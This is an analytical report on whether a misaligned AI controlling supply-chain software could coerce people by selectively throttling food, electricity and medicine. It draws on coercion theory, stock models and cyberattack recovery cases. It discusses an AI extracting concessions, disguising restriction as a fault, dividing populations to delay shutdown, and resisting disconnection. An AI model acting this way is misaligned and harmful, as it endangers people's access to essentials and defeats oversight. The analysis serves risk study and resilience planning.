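# Whether a hostile AI could sustain selective supply throttling against human operators

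## What does it mean for an AI to throttle supplies selectively?

Selective throttling means cutting or slowing supplies to chosen people or places while others still receive theirs. Utilities do a mild version of this when they black out one district to keep a hospital running in another. Writers on AI risk worry about a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. If such a system ran the software behind food, energy and medicine, it might keep supplying people who cooperated and restrict deliveries to people who refused. This would give it leverage, the power to change what people do by making refusal worse for them than compliance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes something close to this, a misaligned AI that breaks into critical systems to gain a bargaining position. This report examines a case in which the AI doesn't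 need to break in, because the companies that own the systems have already given it the job of running them.

In this report, "operators" means the people who run utilities, warehouses, transport, shops and pharmacies, including their managers. They can switch software off and work by hand, and most of the dispute is about how much that would help them.

### Neighbouring problems

Selective throttling differs from a total cut-off, which is in some ways easier to carry out. An AI that stopped all medicine everywhere would do enormous harm, but it would have nothing left to offer anyone who gave in. Selective throttling preserves that reward and gives well-supplied people a reason to want the system kept on. Unlike a total cut-off, though, it leaves goods in the area that people can share, sell or drive across town, so the AI has to keep those goods from reaching the people it has cut off.

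People could also use an obedient AI to restrict supplies. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) contrasts takeover by a misaligned system with the concentration of power that would follow if a few humans controlled a very capable one. The shortage would look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ because a court can jail a person or a board can dismiss one. A misaligned AI would also have to find a substitute for the soldiers and clerks who are usually willing to carry out a human ruler's order to starve a city.

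Humans can also lose influence gradually. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people handing over supply chains and other critical decisions step by step, until they cannot separate essential infrastructure from AI without risking collapse. This process involves no demands or punishment for refusing them, but it matters for throttling because such dependence makes switching the software off more harmful.

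In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) studies AI systems that actively seize power, leaving aside human misuse and slow loss of influence. One form of power he distinguishes is "power-over", roughly the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not. An AI that throttles supplies to make people comply is seeking this kind of power. Bales argues that an AI might want it to use human labour, or to stop humans from threatening it, for instance by shutting it down.

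Both reasons are weaker for the most capable AIs. A self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could together maintain and reproduce themselves without human labour, would have little need to make people work for it, and if it were strong enough it would have little to fear. Bales therefore argues that the case for AI using power over people requires capabilities that are neither too weak nor too strong, and he leaves open whether such a middle range exists. He also points out that trade may get an AI what it wants at less risk than force, since force invites retaliation. Throttling has elements of both, because it uses an economic tool but the people whose supplies are restricted would probably see it as an attack.

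### An invented region

The example here is an invented region of one million people with one grocery distributor, one electricity utility and one medicine wholesaler. The same AI runs the planning and control software at all three companies, which still employ drivers, warehouse staff, engineers and managers. The set-up deliberately favours the AI, because with a single supplier of each good, nobody can order from a competitor. If throttling would fail here, it should fail more easily in places with several suppliers.

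This set-up is plausible for medicines. Finland distributes them through a "single-channel system" (Sarnola and Linnolahti, 2019, *A regulatory perspective on the availability of medicines and medicine shortages*). A manufacturer signs an exclusive contract with one wholesaler, and pharmacies can typically get that product only there. The wholesaler Oriola serves the whole Finnish pharmacy market from a central warehouse and distribution centre in Espoo and delivers orders within 24 hours, according to its *Distribution* page. The United States has more competition, but its distributors are very large. Cencora handles roughly a third of the country's drug distribution (Robinson, 2026, *Q&A*, an interview with a Cencora executive).

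### One box of insulin, five layers

Suppose a pharmacy in the region dispenses a box of insulin and needs to replace it. The replacement passes through five layers of decisions before it reaches the next patient. Some of these layers contain a gate, a point in a supply chain where goods move only if software approves or directs the movement.

Stock records and forecasts come first. The pharmacy's software subtracts the box and compares the remaining count with a reorder point, which in the simplest version is

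reorder point = daily sales × days until delivery + safety stock.

A pharmacy that sells four boxes of insulin a day, waits one day for delivery and keeps eight in reserve will reorder when its recorded stock falls to twelve. The wholesaler's software adds up such orders, predicts next month's demand and decides how much to buy from manufacturers. Both steps depend on an accurate count. If the record shows thirty boxes but the fridge holds ten, no order goes out. A person can count the boxes in the fridge and phone the wholesaler. People would forecast demand for thousands of products badly, but repeating last month's order works tolerably well for insulin because patients use it at a steady rate.

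Permission and payment come next, where software determines whether a sale may go ahead and who pays. Doctors can easily replace a lost electronic prescription. Pharmacists interviewed for *English community pharmacists' experiences of using electronic transmission of prescriptions* asked surgeries to reissue missing ones on paper. But they had to know that a prescription was missing, and one pharmacy found out four or five days late.

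Checks on the medicine itself are stricter. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016), a pharmacist must check the unique code on each pack against a central database when supplying it. If technical problems prevent the check, Article 29 requires the pharmacist to record the code and verify it once the problem is solved, so the patient can still have the medicine. If the check indicates that the pack may be fake, Article 30 forbids supplying it. False alarms from the database would therefore block supply even though an outage would not. Sarnola and Linnolahti saw this possibility when the system was new. Their worst case was a disruption across the whole supply chain, with packs quarantined because of missing data or alerts. American law is similar. Wholesalers exchange electronic tracing data for individual packages, and the FDA's *What do I need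 to know about supply chain security requirements* includes a duty to investigate and quarantine suspect products.

On 21 February 2024, the American claims processor Change Healthcare disconnected its own systems after a breach. *Full Military Pharmacy Operations Restored After Change Healthcare Cyberattack* (Defense Health Agency, 2024) reports that affected military pharmacies and some retail pharmacies could not process claims or fill prescriptions for a time. Staff at the military pharmacies used offline procedures, checking medicines and doses by hand, until the connection was restored about six weeks later, on 2 April (Defense Health Agency, *Military Pharmacies Restored to Full Operations After Change Healthcare Cyberattack*, 2024). The work was slower, and officials asked patients to bear with the delays (Cohen, *Cyberattack slows prescription processing at military pharmacies*,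 2024). Some patients at retail pharmacies paid out of pocket. A payment failure therefore favours people who have cash, even when nobody intends it to.

Selective throttling would come most naturally in routing. Software assigns crates to vans every day and, when there are too few boxes, allocates them among pharmacies. Reordering a list is enough to serve one town and skip another. Without the software, a dispatcher can work from last week's printed routes and drivers mostly know their rounds, but deliveries are slower and the range of goods is sometimes narrower. In September 2017, Oriola introduced new business and warehouse software in Finland, which disrupted picking and delivery. Oriola (2017) told investors that it had put on extra shifts to keep critical medicines moving and had released other products only in part. The company lost about €4 million in sales that month. This is decent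 evidence that people can set priorities when logistics software works badly. But the software wasn't working against them, and nobody was trying to stop Oriola from spending money on the problem.

Machine control is the software that operates the warehouse's conveyors, cranes, cold rooms and doors. How workers can get supplies out without it depends on the building. In a warehouse with aisles and shelves, a worker can walk in and take the box. In a dense automated store, cranes fetch bins from racks that leave no room to walk, so the worker needs local controls for the crane, or tools and a good deal of time. The electricity utility has the same problem with its switches and substations, but its workers don't have the option of carrying the supply out by hand.

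Human handling is the last layer. A driver unloads the crate, and a pharmacist checks the prescription and gives the box to the patient, while software assigns the shifts and prints the labels. People can also improvise. The Finnish medicines regulator, Fimea, explains in *How are medicines supplied to users in Finland?* that a pharmacy that has run out of a product can look for an interchangeable one. In a 2013 study that Sarnola and Linnolahti cite, 80% of the Finnish pharmacies surveyed had shortages daily or almost daily, but only a third of shortages caused problems, mainly because a substitute was available. An AI that held back a single brand might therefore achieve nothing.

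Improvisation has limits, though. The review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* collected accounts from patients with migraine, chronic pain or mental illness who could not get their regular treatment during such attacks. Some of those with mental illness reported new side effects after clinicians switched them to a substitute for the medicine they could not get. Many of these accounts come from social media posts, so they are evidence that the harm occurs but can't establish how often.

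### The disconnect objection

The disconnect objection is that throttling fails because operators can cut the software off and run supplies by hand. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists this as one of the key questions policymakers asked its author. The objection is sometimes dismissed too quickly.

The strongest argument that operators could withstand selective throttling starts from the fact that people still move most goods, and a driver with a paper list can make deliveries without a server. Much equipment also has local controls, because engineers expect networks to fail, and operators can physically cut network links so that the AI's commands no longer reach the warehouse or the substation. Manual fallback means running a service with people, paper and local controls after its usual software is lost or cut off. It does not have to match normal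 service, only to meet the minimum need, which is the share of normal supply below which serious harm begins. The manual ceiling is the largest share of normal supply that people can keep up without the AI-run software. If the region's staff could deliver 60% of normal medicine supply by hand and serious harm began below 50% (both numbers are invented), they could refuse the AI's demands for as long as they could keep working. Selective throttling also makes this easier than a total cutoff would, because the goods are already nearby and the supplied half of the region can pass some along.

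The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators of critical infrastructure to be able to isolate vital control systems for three months while maintaining critical services. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has asked for plans covering weeks or months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. These targets are little evidence of how many operators could meet them today. In July 2026, the two agencies published joint technical advice (CISA, 2026). That advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), warns that isolation triggers manual processes and interrupts communication with other utilities, that operators must build the isolation points in advance, and that complete physical isolation may not be feasible for organisations with scattered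 sites.

Even a company that can disconnect its systems may decide not to. When hackers got into an outside application used by the American medicine wholesaler McKesson in August 2026, the company said it was not proactively disconnecting systems, as Greig (2026) reported in *Pharmaceutical giant McKesson warns of 'service degradation' following cyberattack*. That may well have been the right decision, since the attackers were stealing data and customers could still use the services.

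Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that switching a system off is often practical and effective. They add that it assumes people can notice the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. They also ask who can authorise the stop. Someone who thinks throttling could survive disconnection has three replies available, and each attacks one of these points:

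- The automation reply is that machines do so much of the work that the manual ceiling falls below the minimum need, or that they impose physical exclusion, keeping people away from goods or equipment by locks, machines or force.
- The authority reply is that the AI holds delegated authority, a right to decide who gets what, given to it by law, contract or company policy, so that operators who bypass it break a rule and may find no one with clear power to order a halt, a power that *The Law of Stop* (2026) finds US law has not allocated for AI agents.
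- The deception reply is that operators never disconnect, because they take the restriction for an ordinary shortage or a fault.

### How long counts as sustained

Almost any serious software failure restricts supplies for a few days. Throttling counts as sustained only if it lasts beyond existing stocks and beyond the time needed to repair or replace the software. Write *S* for the number of days that stocks can cover the gap, *R* for the number of days that repair or replacement takes, and *T* for how long the restriction lasts. Stocks run down while engineers work, so the two periods overlap, and the condition is

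*T* > max(*S*, *R*).

If stocks lasted 20 days and installing new software took 45, patients would face 25 days of shortages, during which the AI might win concessions. But the throttling would not count as sustained if it ended when the new software started.

Published cases give a rough sense of scale. Finland requires reserves of critical and widely used medicines worth 3 to 10 months of average supply, depending on the product, according to Sarnola and Linnolahti. The Change Healthcare link took about six weeks to restore. Oriola's trouble lasted much longer. In the third quarter of the following year, the company still blamed inefficiencies partly on the new Finnish system, although medicines had kept moving (Oriola, 2018). *R* depends on when supply gets back above the minimum need, which can happen long before the software works properly.

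An AI would therefore have to restrict a medicine with a ten-month reserve for most of a year to meet the definition. Stocks of fresh food last only days, so the threshold there depends almost entirely on repair time. Stocks count towards *S* only if people can get at them, so a reserve behind doors that the AI controls adds nothing to *S* until somebody opens the doors.

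## When does withholding supplies give leverage, and when does the leverage run out?

Threatening a shortage gives leverage only under certain conditions, and if one of them is missing, a worse shortage doesn't make up for it. The American economist Thomas Schelling developed the standard account of these conditions for the Cold War in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*.

In "The Diplomacy of Violence," the first chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling separates coercion from brute force. An army can take a town by brute force, but if it threatens to hurt the townspeople unless they surrender, it is using coercion and depends on their choice. The victims therefore have to know what the coercer wants and believe that the harm will come if they refuse. The harm also has to be worse than giving in, and it has to stop if they comply.

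Suppose the AI in the invented region tells the regional government that the northern towns will get no insulin until the government signs over a second data centre. The threat would hurt if the towns had no other insulin, and people would believe it as soon as the delivery vans stopped coming. The AI's promise to make no more demands would be harder to believe, because the second data centre would make it stronger and nothing would prevent it from asking for a third.

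Human coercers often fail at this point. *The Art of Coercion* (2025), by the political scientist Reid Pauly, reports that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31% of the time, depending on the count. Pauly blames an "assurance dilemma", in which whatever a coercer does to make its threat more believable also makes its promise to hold back if the target complies less believable. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programmes but didn't fully disclose them. Its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and he chose defiance.

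Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), tested part of this idea by having a national sample of Americans read about an invented dispute with China. Making China more powerful made its threats more credible and its promises of restraint less credible, while a history of restraint made those promises more credible. An AI that had just turned on the companies that installed it would have power but no history of restraint, so its promises would probably be hard to believe.

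Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, distinguishes deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting, from "compellence", which aims to make them act. A coercer can wait indefinitely behind a deterrent threat, but usually has to start carrying out a compellent one before anyone believes it, and then has to be able to keep it up until the victim yields. Withholding supplies suits compellence because it starts gently. Schelling's example is a landlord who turns off a tenant's water and electricity instead of dragging the family out. Nobody gets hurt on the first day, and there is no obvious moment to fight back. In June 1945, President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army until it left a part of northern Italy that it had occupied against Allied plans. The French withdrew because they depended completely on those supplies.

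But slow pressure also gives the victim time to find another supply. When Fidel Castro cut off the water to the American naval base at Guantánamo in 1964, the Americans shipped water in and built a desalination plant. Schelling points out that leaving would have been a conspicuous surrender, and people will endure a lot to avoid that. Human operators would be just as stubborn if an AI's demands were public.

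The French army had one supplier, while the navy could supply Guantánamo by sea. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extends this difference to whole networks. Trade, payments and data tend to pass through a few hubs because hubs are efficient, and once everyone uses a hub it is hard to persuade them all to leave. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others its use (the "chokepoint effect"). A state can have the first power without the second. The United States and its allies could both monitor SWIFT, the international bank-messaging system, and cut countries out of it, but on the internet the United States could oblige companies to hand over information and had no domestic institutions for ordering them to exclude another country. These effects mostly don't apply to commodities that have many suppliers and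 need no shared infrastructure.

The region's medicine wholesaler is a hub in this sense. Its planning software would show the AI every pharmacy's stock, so the AI would get the panopticon effect with almost no extra effort. The chokepoint effect would be harder to achieve, because SWIFT's managers obeyed governments that could punish them, whereas the wholesaler's managers can tell a driver to ignore the software's instructions. Disconnecting the software would also stop the AI from seeing the stock.

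### How long the stocks last

Operators who refuse the AI's demands and disconnect it have to live on what they can deliver by hand plus whatever is in store. Three quantities describe their position:

- *v* is the minimum need, as a share of normal supply.
- *m*(*t*) is the share of normal supply that people deliver by hand *t* days after disconnection. The level at which it stops rising is the manual ceiling.
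- *S* now stands for the reachable stock itself, measured in days of normal supply. How long it lasts is what the model works out.

On any day when *m*(*t*) is below *v*, people draw the difference from stock. The threat bites on the first day *D* for which

∫₀ᴰ (*v* − *m*(*t*)) d*t* > *S*,

which means that the daily gaps since disconnection add up to more than the stock. All the numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real region.

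Suppose that *v* = 0.6 and that manual supply rises evenly from 0.2 to 0.6 over the first ten days, as staff find the paper forms and learn the routes. The gap shrinks from 0.4 to nothing, averaging 0.2, so the total shortfall is 2 days' supply. A region with more than 2 days' supply in reach never drops below its minimum need, so the threat gives the AI no leverage there. A region with only one day's supply would run out towards the end of day three and suffer real harm for a week, after which the harm would stop even if nobody had given in.

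Now suppose that manual supply gets stuck at 0.5. It rises evenly from 0.2 to 0.5 in ten days, which uses up 2.5 days' supply, and from then on the region falls short by 0.1 every day. A 10-day stock has 7.5 days' supply left at that point, enough for another 75 days. It runs out on about day 85, and after that the shortage lasts until someone repairs the software or raises the ceiling. Small changes in the ceiling make a large difference:

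| Manual ceiling, reached on day 10 | Daily gap afterwards | Day on which a 10-day stock runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 45 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 85 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 165 |
| 0.60 | none | never |

Lasting leverage depends on whether the manual ceiling stays below the minimum need. If it does, any finite stock eventually runs out, so stocks only postpone the harm. Repair time also matters, because a repair as quick as Change Healthcare's six weeks would be finished just before the stock ran out, even with a ceiling of 0.40.

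The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. It assumes that people ration from the first day and take only enough from stock to reach 60%. If they kept consuming at the normal rate, the same 10-day stock with a ceiling of 0.5 would run out on day 17. Early rationing therefore helps more than a much bigger warehouse would, but it is hard to organise if nobody has admitted there is a problem.

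Averages also hide which goods arrive and where they go. Half of the normal medicine supply could include all of the insulin, because a dispatcher with too few vans can load insulin before cough syrup, much as Oriola prioritized critical medicines in 2017. One town could also get everything while the next gets nothing. Electricity fits the model badly because a region can store little of it, and a shortage causes problems within hours wherever there is no generator or battery.

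Finally, managers might start bargaining in the first week if they expected the stock to run out on day 85 and the repair to take 120 days. The AI's leverage therefore depends partly on what they believe the ceiling is. Managers whose utility has practised working by hand are harder to frighten than those whose utility has only written a plan.

### What selectivity costs the AI and what it gains

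Everything above describes the region after disconnection. Before that, the AI is still serving some people, and they can share.

Suppose it cuts 200,000 of the region's million people to 30% of normal supply and gives the other 800,000 their full share. The restricted group needs another 30% each to reach the minimum of 60%. If every well-supplied person passed on 7.5% of a normal share, that would cover it. In general, if the AI restricts a fraction *f* of the population to a share *r* and fully serves the rest, sharing can bring everyone up to the minimum as long as

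*f*(1 − *r*) ≤ 1 − *v*.

With *v* = 0.6, the AI could cut off 40% of the region entirely and the remaining supplies would, in principle, still be just enough for everyone. People would share less than this requires, because they hoard when they are frightened. The AI could also punish towns that shared, if it could see them doing it, but that would enlarge the group with nothing to lose. Or it could supply the favoured towns with only what they needed, but that would remove most of the reward for obeying.

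In return, the AI gets a divided population. With a manual ceiling of 0.5, disconnecting the AI would raise the restricted 200,000 from 30% of normal supply to 50% and cut the other four-fifths of the population from 100% to 50%. That majority might well disconnect it anyway, out of decency or fear of being next, but they would have a reason to delay, and some of them would be the managers with access to the switch. This advantage shrinks as the AI restricts more people. Once it had completely cut off more than half of the region, disconnecting would also increase total supply.

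Selective throttling also helps the AI convince people that supplies will return if they comply, a kind of promise that Schelling says coercers find hard to make. If a town gives in and the delivery vans return that afternoon, the next town can see that complying restores supplies. The AI can also keep feeding the engineers and technicians it depends on.

### What the AI needs from people

That dependence gives people leverage. An essay on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes this argument about a more extreme scenario, in which an AI kills everyone at once. The AI would probably be killing itself too, because its data centres need electricity, and people run the power stations and make the spare parts. The chips last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, and much of the necessary knowledge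 is in the heads of particular engineers.

The essay argues that if the AI tried to learn the work first, it would have to test its skills, and people are more likely to notice a machine running its own chip factory than one lying about its goals. Enslaving or persuading the necessary workers would also be hard, according to the essay, because there are a great many of them in many countries. A commenter objected that the essay misses obvious partial solutions because it never tries to solve these problems from the AI's side.

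Selective throttling is a partial solution to the AI's dependence on human labour, because it keeps the workers alive and gives them a reason to turn up. That dependence is therefore a good argument against extermination but a much weaker one against throttling. It does show that people could restrict the AI's supplies in return. However, withholding new chips would take years to hurt the AI, while the region's fresh food lasts days. Withholding electricity works at once, provided that operators control the switches and know which buildings to cut off.

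Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, puts this kind of bargaining into a formal model. People and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI cares nothing for people. An agreement that leaves people better off than they were before AI is possible only if

share people need < (1 − the AI's independence) + the cost people can impose.

Independence here is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help. Suppose meeting people's needs takes 30% of that full output. If the AI could produce 60% alone, human cooperation adds 40%, so there is room for a deal. If it could produce 80% alone, cooperation adds only 20%, and there is no room for a deal unless people can also threaten to destroy more than 10% of its output.

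One further result is that an AI with overwhelming bargaining power gives people only enough to keep them working, or what they would have if talks failed, whichever is better for them. For the region's operators, that fallback is mostly the manual ceiling, so raising the ceiling improves the worst terms they might have to accept, even if they never disconnect. A second result is that if the AI can get the same labour from several interchangeable groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal. Drivers at one depot could strike and achieve nothing if the AI could get another depot's drivers to replace them in exchange for food. A strike across all the depots, or by the few engineers who can maintain a substation, would be much harder to break.

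Mohseni's model explicitly assumes that more capable AIs become more independent and bargain harder, and that the damage people can do shrinks relative to the AI's output. Most of the results treat each side as a single party. The model doesn't include stocks or repair times, so it can't be used to predict which side would run out first.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, study dependence over many generations of AI systems. Systems that share the same technology tend to fail together and then need people to restore them. If people prefer to restore the systems that helped them, helpful behaviour can spread even though it uses up the AI's resources in normal times. This works only if people can identify the helpful systems accurately enough and the AIs can't easily restore themselves. The model doesn't assume that any AI reasons about its situation,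 so it has little bearing on a single crisis. It does show that humans are weakened by a free-rider problem, because checking which systems deserve restoring takes effort while everyone shares the benefits, which tempts people to leave the work to others. In the region, the 800,000 well-supplied people would have a strong reason to reinstall the system that had served them.

A third model seems to support the opposite conclusion. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI gains by seizing control from people who might shut it down. The AI earns one unit of reward per period and values each period's reward at 99% of the previous period's. If it cooperates and faces a 1% chance of shutdown in every period, its expected total is about 50 units. If it takes over, it takes a one-time loss and then collects about 99 units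 with no further risk. The AI therefore gains by taking over whenever the one-time loss is less than about 49 units.

The result depends heavily on assuming that takeover always succeeds and that the full reward continues afterwards without people. If losing human labour halved the AI's reward per period, the 99 units would fall to 49.5, and the AI would not benefit from takeover even if taking over used no resources. A 50% chance of success has the same effect if failure means shutdown. Throttling fits the model even less well than takeover does, because it leaves people able to respond and would probably make them much keener to shut the AI down.

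### Sanctions, gas and rare earths

Researchers still disagree about how often states succeed by withholding goods from one another. The best-known count, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, lists 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about 34%. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 and accepted five. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, he attributed 18 of the others to the direct or indirect use of force and argued that in eight more the target never made the concession. He excluded another six as trade disputes. Elliott defended the original study, and Pape maintained his position in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). The later edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) uses 174 case studies, but more cases don't settle what counts as a success. Drezner (2026),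 in *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions*, calls the record across five datasets "statistical mediocrity".

Pape's stricter count is more relevant to an AI without soldiers, because it excludes cases where military force produced the result. His reason for leaving out trade disputes applies less well, because an AI might ask for something small. Both counts also miss threats that worked before anyone imposed a sanction. Few sanctions resemble cutting off a city's insulin. Most make a country poorer over several years, during which it can look for other suppliers. According to *The Story of Sanctions*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, this is why sanctions by a single country usually fail. The low success rates are therefore decent evidence that coercion fails when the target can find substitutes, but weak evidence about what people would do without any.

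Russia's gas cuts of 2022 are closer to throttling. Russia had supplied more than 40% of the European Union's imported gas. In April it stopped deliveries to Poland and Bulgaria, which had refused its new payment terms. It later cut off or reduced supplies to several other countries, while Hungary kept receiving gas. By September the main pipeline to Germany carried no gas. Gas prices in August reached more than ten times their usual level of a few years earlier, and some factories closed.

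European governments kept supporting Ukraine. They bought liquefied gas from elsewhere and filled their storage to about 95% by November, and consumers used almost a fifth less gas than normal that winter. In the model's terms, Europe had a large *S*, raised *m* by using other suppliers, and lowered *v* by turning down the heating. A mild winter helped. Explosions in late September had wrecked most of the Nord Stream pipelines, so Russia could no longer offer to restore much of what it had withheld. Russia also lost most of its best market, so it could not comfortably keep up the pressure.

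China did better with rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, after large American tariff increases, it began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Licensing lets officials restrict supply selectively, by approving one company's order and leaving another's pending. Within weeks, some carmakers had to stop production lines for lack of magnets. The United States relaxed several of its own export restrictions that summer. China announced much broader controls in October, and within a month the two governments agreed to suspend these and some of the American measures for a year. The licensing rules from April stayed in place.

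We can't tell how much of this came from withholding magnets, since each side was pressing the other in several ways at once. But the case meets most of the theory's conditions. Manufacturers held small stocks, and new refineries take years to build, so the substitute supply stayed below what factories needed. China's demands were limited, and it could restart shipments by approving paperwork. Europe replaced enough gas within a year for Russia's leverage to fade, but magnet buyers had no prospect of replacing their supply that quickly.

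Russia and China also controlled the physical source of the supplies they withheld. Germany could not have got more gas by disabling Gazprom's computers, because the wells were in Siberia. The AI in the invented region starts with neither wells nor refineries. The insulin is in a warehouse a few miles from the patients, the people looking after it want to deliver it, and the manufacturer takes orders by telephone. Unless the AI can keep those people out of the building, it has little leverage, because they can restart deliveries themselves.

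## How well do operators cope after disconnecting their systems?

Companies have often had to work without their software because criminals or hostile governments broke into it. None of the attackers in the cases below was an AI, and most wanted money. But the staff faced roughly the same problem as the region's operators would. They still had most of their goods and equipment but had lost the system that directed their use.

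The share of normal output that people reached by hand matters most here, because it is the closest thing we have to a measurement of the most that people can produce manually. Companies rarely publish this figure, so the table gives rough estimates based on delivery or sales figures.

| Case | What failed | Who disconnected | First service without the usual software | Share of normal output | Full recovery |
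|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian electricity, December 2015 | Remote control of substations | Attackers cut the power; the utilities then switched to manual control | Within hours | All customers back in about 6 hours | Over 2 months for the control centres |
| Norsk Hydro (aluminium), March 2019 | Office systems and some production systems | The company | Same day | Near normal at smelters; about 50% in the extrusion division | Months for some office systems |
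| Colonial Pipeline (fuel), May 2021 | Business systems, including billing | The company | 2 to 3 days, on some lines | About 10% over four days (estimate) | 8 days |
| Co-op (UK groceries), spring 2025 | Stock ordering | The company | Not published | Not published | About 2 weeks for ordering, longer for shelves |
| UNFI (US groceries), June 2025 | Ordering and shipping | The company | By day 5, in part | Not published; sales about 80% over three weeks (estimate) | About 3 weeks for deliveries |
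| Stryker (medical equipment), March 2026 | Ordering, manufacturing and shipping | Attackers wiped computers | By day 4, for some orders | Not published; sales about 80% over three weeks (estimate) | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Albert Heijn (Dutch groceries), October 2026 | Distribution centres and online orders | The company | None reported | Not published | 4 days for shops, about 12 for home delivery |

### Failures of equipment

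On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control screens of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened switches at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The companies sent crews to close the switches by hand and restored power to everyone within about six hours. The attackers had also damaged the devices that let the control centres operate substations remotely, and the control centres still weren't fully working more than two months later.

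This is the best evidence for the disconnect objection. People kept a grid running in winter with much of its remote control missing, so the manual ceiling for those customers was close to 100%. They could do this because the substations had manual switches and the lines and transformers were intact. The crews' experience of working on site probably also helped. A utility that had removed its local switches or laid off most of its crews would have taken much longer to restore power.

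Some equipment failures cause losses that crews can't reverse by restarting the equipment. In October 2026, hackers made refrigeration systems defrost in hundreds of French supermarkets, as Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Albert Heijn begins restocking as hack traced to foreign servers*, and the chains had to throw away fresh and frozen food. Spoiling food would be an odd way to throttle supply selectively, since the AI couldn't return it to anyone who complied, but it would reduce stocks that the region was counting on.

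Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, had trouble with both equipment and records. When ransomware spread through its network in March 2019, the company isolated its plants and told staff to work by hand. The smelters and power stations carried on almost as usual. A few days later, the extrusion division, which presses aluminium into the shapes that individual customers order, was running at about half its normal capacity. After a week, the division's unit for building parts was still almost at a standstill. At some plants, retired workers came back to help run the lines by hand.

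Within one company, maximum output under manual operation ranged from almost nothing to almost 100% of normal in the same week. The difference seems to have depended mostly on how much information each product needed. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, whereas staff at an extrusion plant need to know which shape and length each customer wants, and by when. If that is right, a grocery distributor with thousands of products and hundreds of shops should cope worse than an electricity utility.

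On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline found ransomware in its business systems and shut down its whole pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel that the US East Coast uses. The pipeline's equipment still worked, and the company stopped it mainly to keep the infection away from the controls. By 10 May, staff were running one section between North Carolina and Maryland under manual control, for as long as the fuel already in storage lasted. By 11 May, the company had delivered about 967,000 barrels, compared with the roughly 10 million it would normally have delivered over those four days.

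Colonial could probably have exceeded that tenth, because it was spending most of its effort on a safe restart. It began restarting the pipeline on 12 May and was back to normal on 15 May. But a year later, the federal pipeline regulator alleged that the company had not prepared properly for manual operation and that this had made the shortages worse. Drivers also made them worse by filling up while they could. Thousands of petrol stations ran out during the outage, which lasted about a week, and some might not have if people had bought fuel at their usual rate.

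### Failures of ordering, billing and records

United Natural Foods (UNFI) distributes food to more than 30,000 shops in North America. After finding intruders in its network on 5 June 2025, it shut down its IT systems and limited shipments, according to Carrier Management (2025). Executives told analysts on a call that the whole delivery network had stopped by the following afternoon, according to IFMA's *Cyberattack shuts down food distributor UNFI* (2025). The food in the company's more than 50 distribution centres was unaffected.

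On a 10 June call, UNFI's chief executive said that the company could supply customers "on a limited basis", depending on which technology platform served them (Just Food). Market of Choice, a UNFI customer with 12 shops in Oregon, heard on 21 June that its weekend deliveries would be complete, but then received much less than it expected. By 24 June, its orders were close to normal (Lookout Eugene-Springfield, 2025). UNFI announced in mid-July that it had fully restored its core operations (Distribution Strategy Group, *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025*, 2025).

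UNFI never published the share of deliveries it made by hand, but a rough guess is possible from its lost sales, which it put at $350 to $400 million. It had sold $8.1 billion of goods in the previous quarter, according to Progressive Grocer's *UNFI Back to Normal Operations After Cyberattack*, which is about $1.9 billion every three weeks. If the disruption lasted three weeks, UNFI kept about four-fifths of its normal sales. That overstates what manual work achieved, because software was coming back during the second and third weeks. UNFI must have kept a far smaller share of its sales in the first few days.

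The British supermarket chain Co-op disconnected parts of its systems in the spring of 2025, after hackers got in. Fortune (2025) reported empty shelves in some Co-op stores. The company took about two weeks to restore its stock-ordering system, and nobody seems to have published how much food reached the shops in the meantime. Managers gave priority to shops in remote places, including Scottish islands, where the Co-op may be the only grocer. People can also throttle supply selectively without the software, and here they did so to protect the customers with the fewest alternatives.

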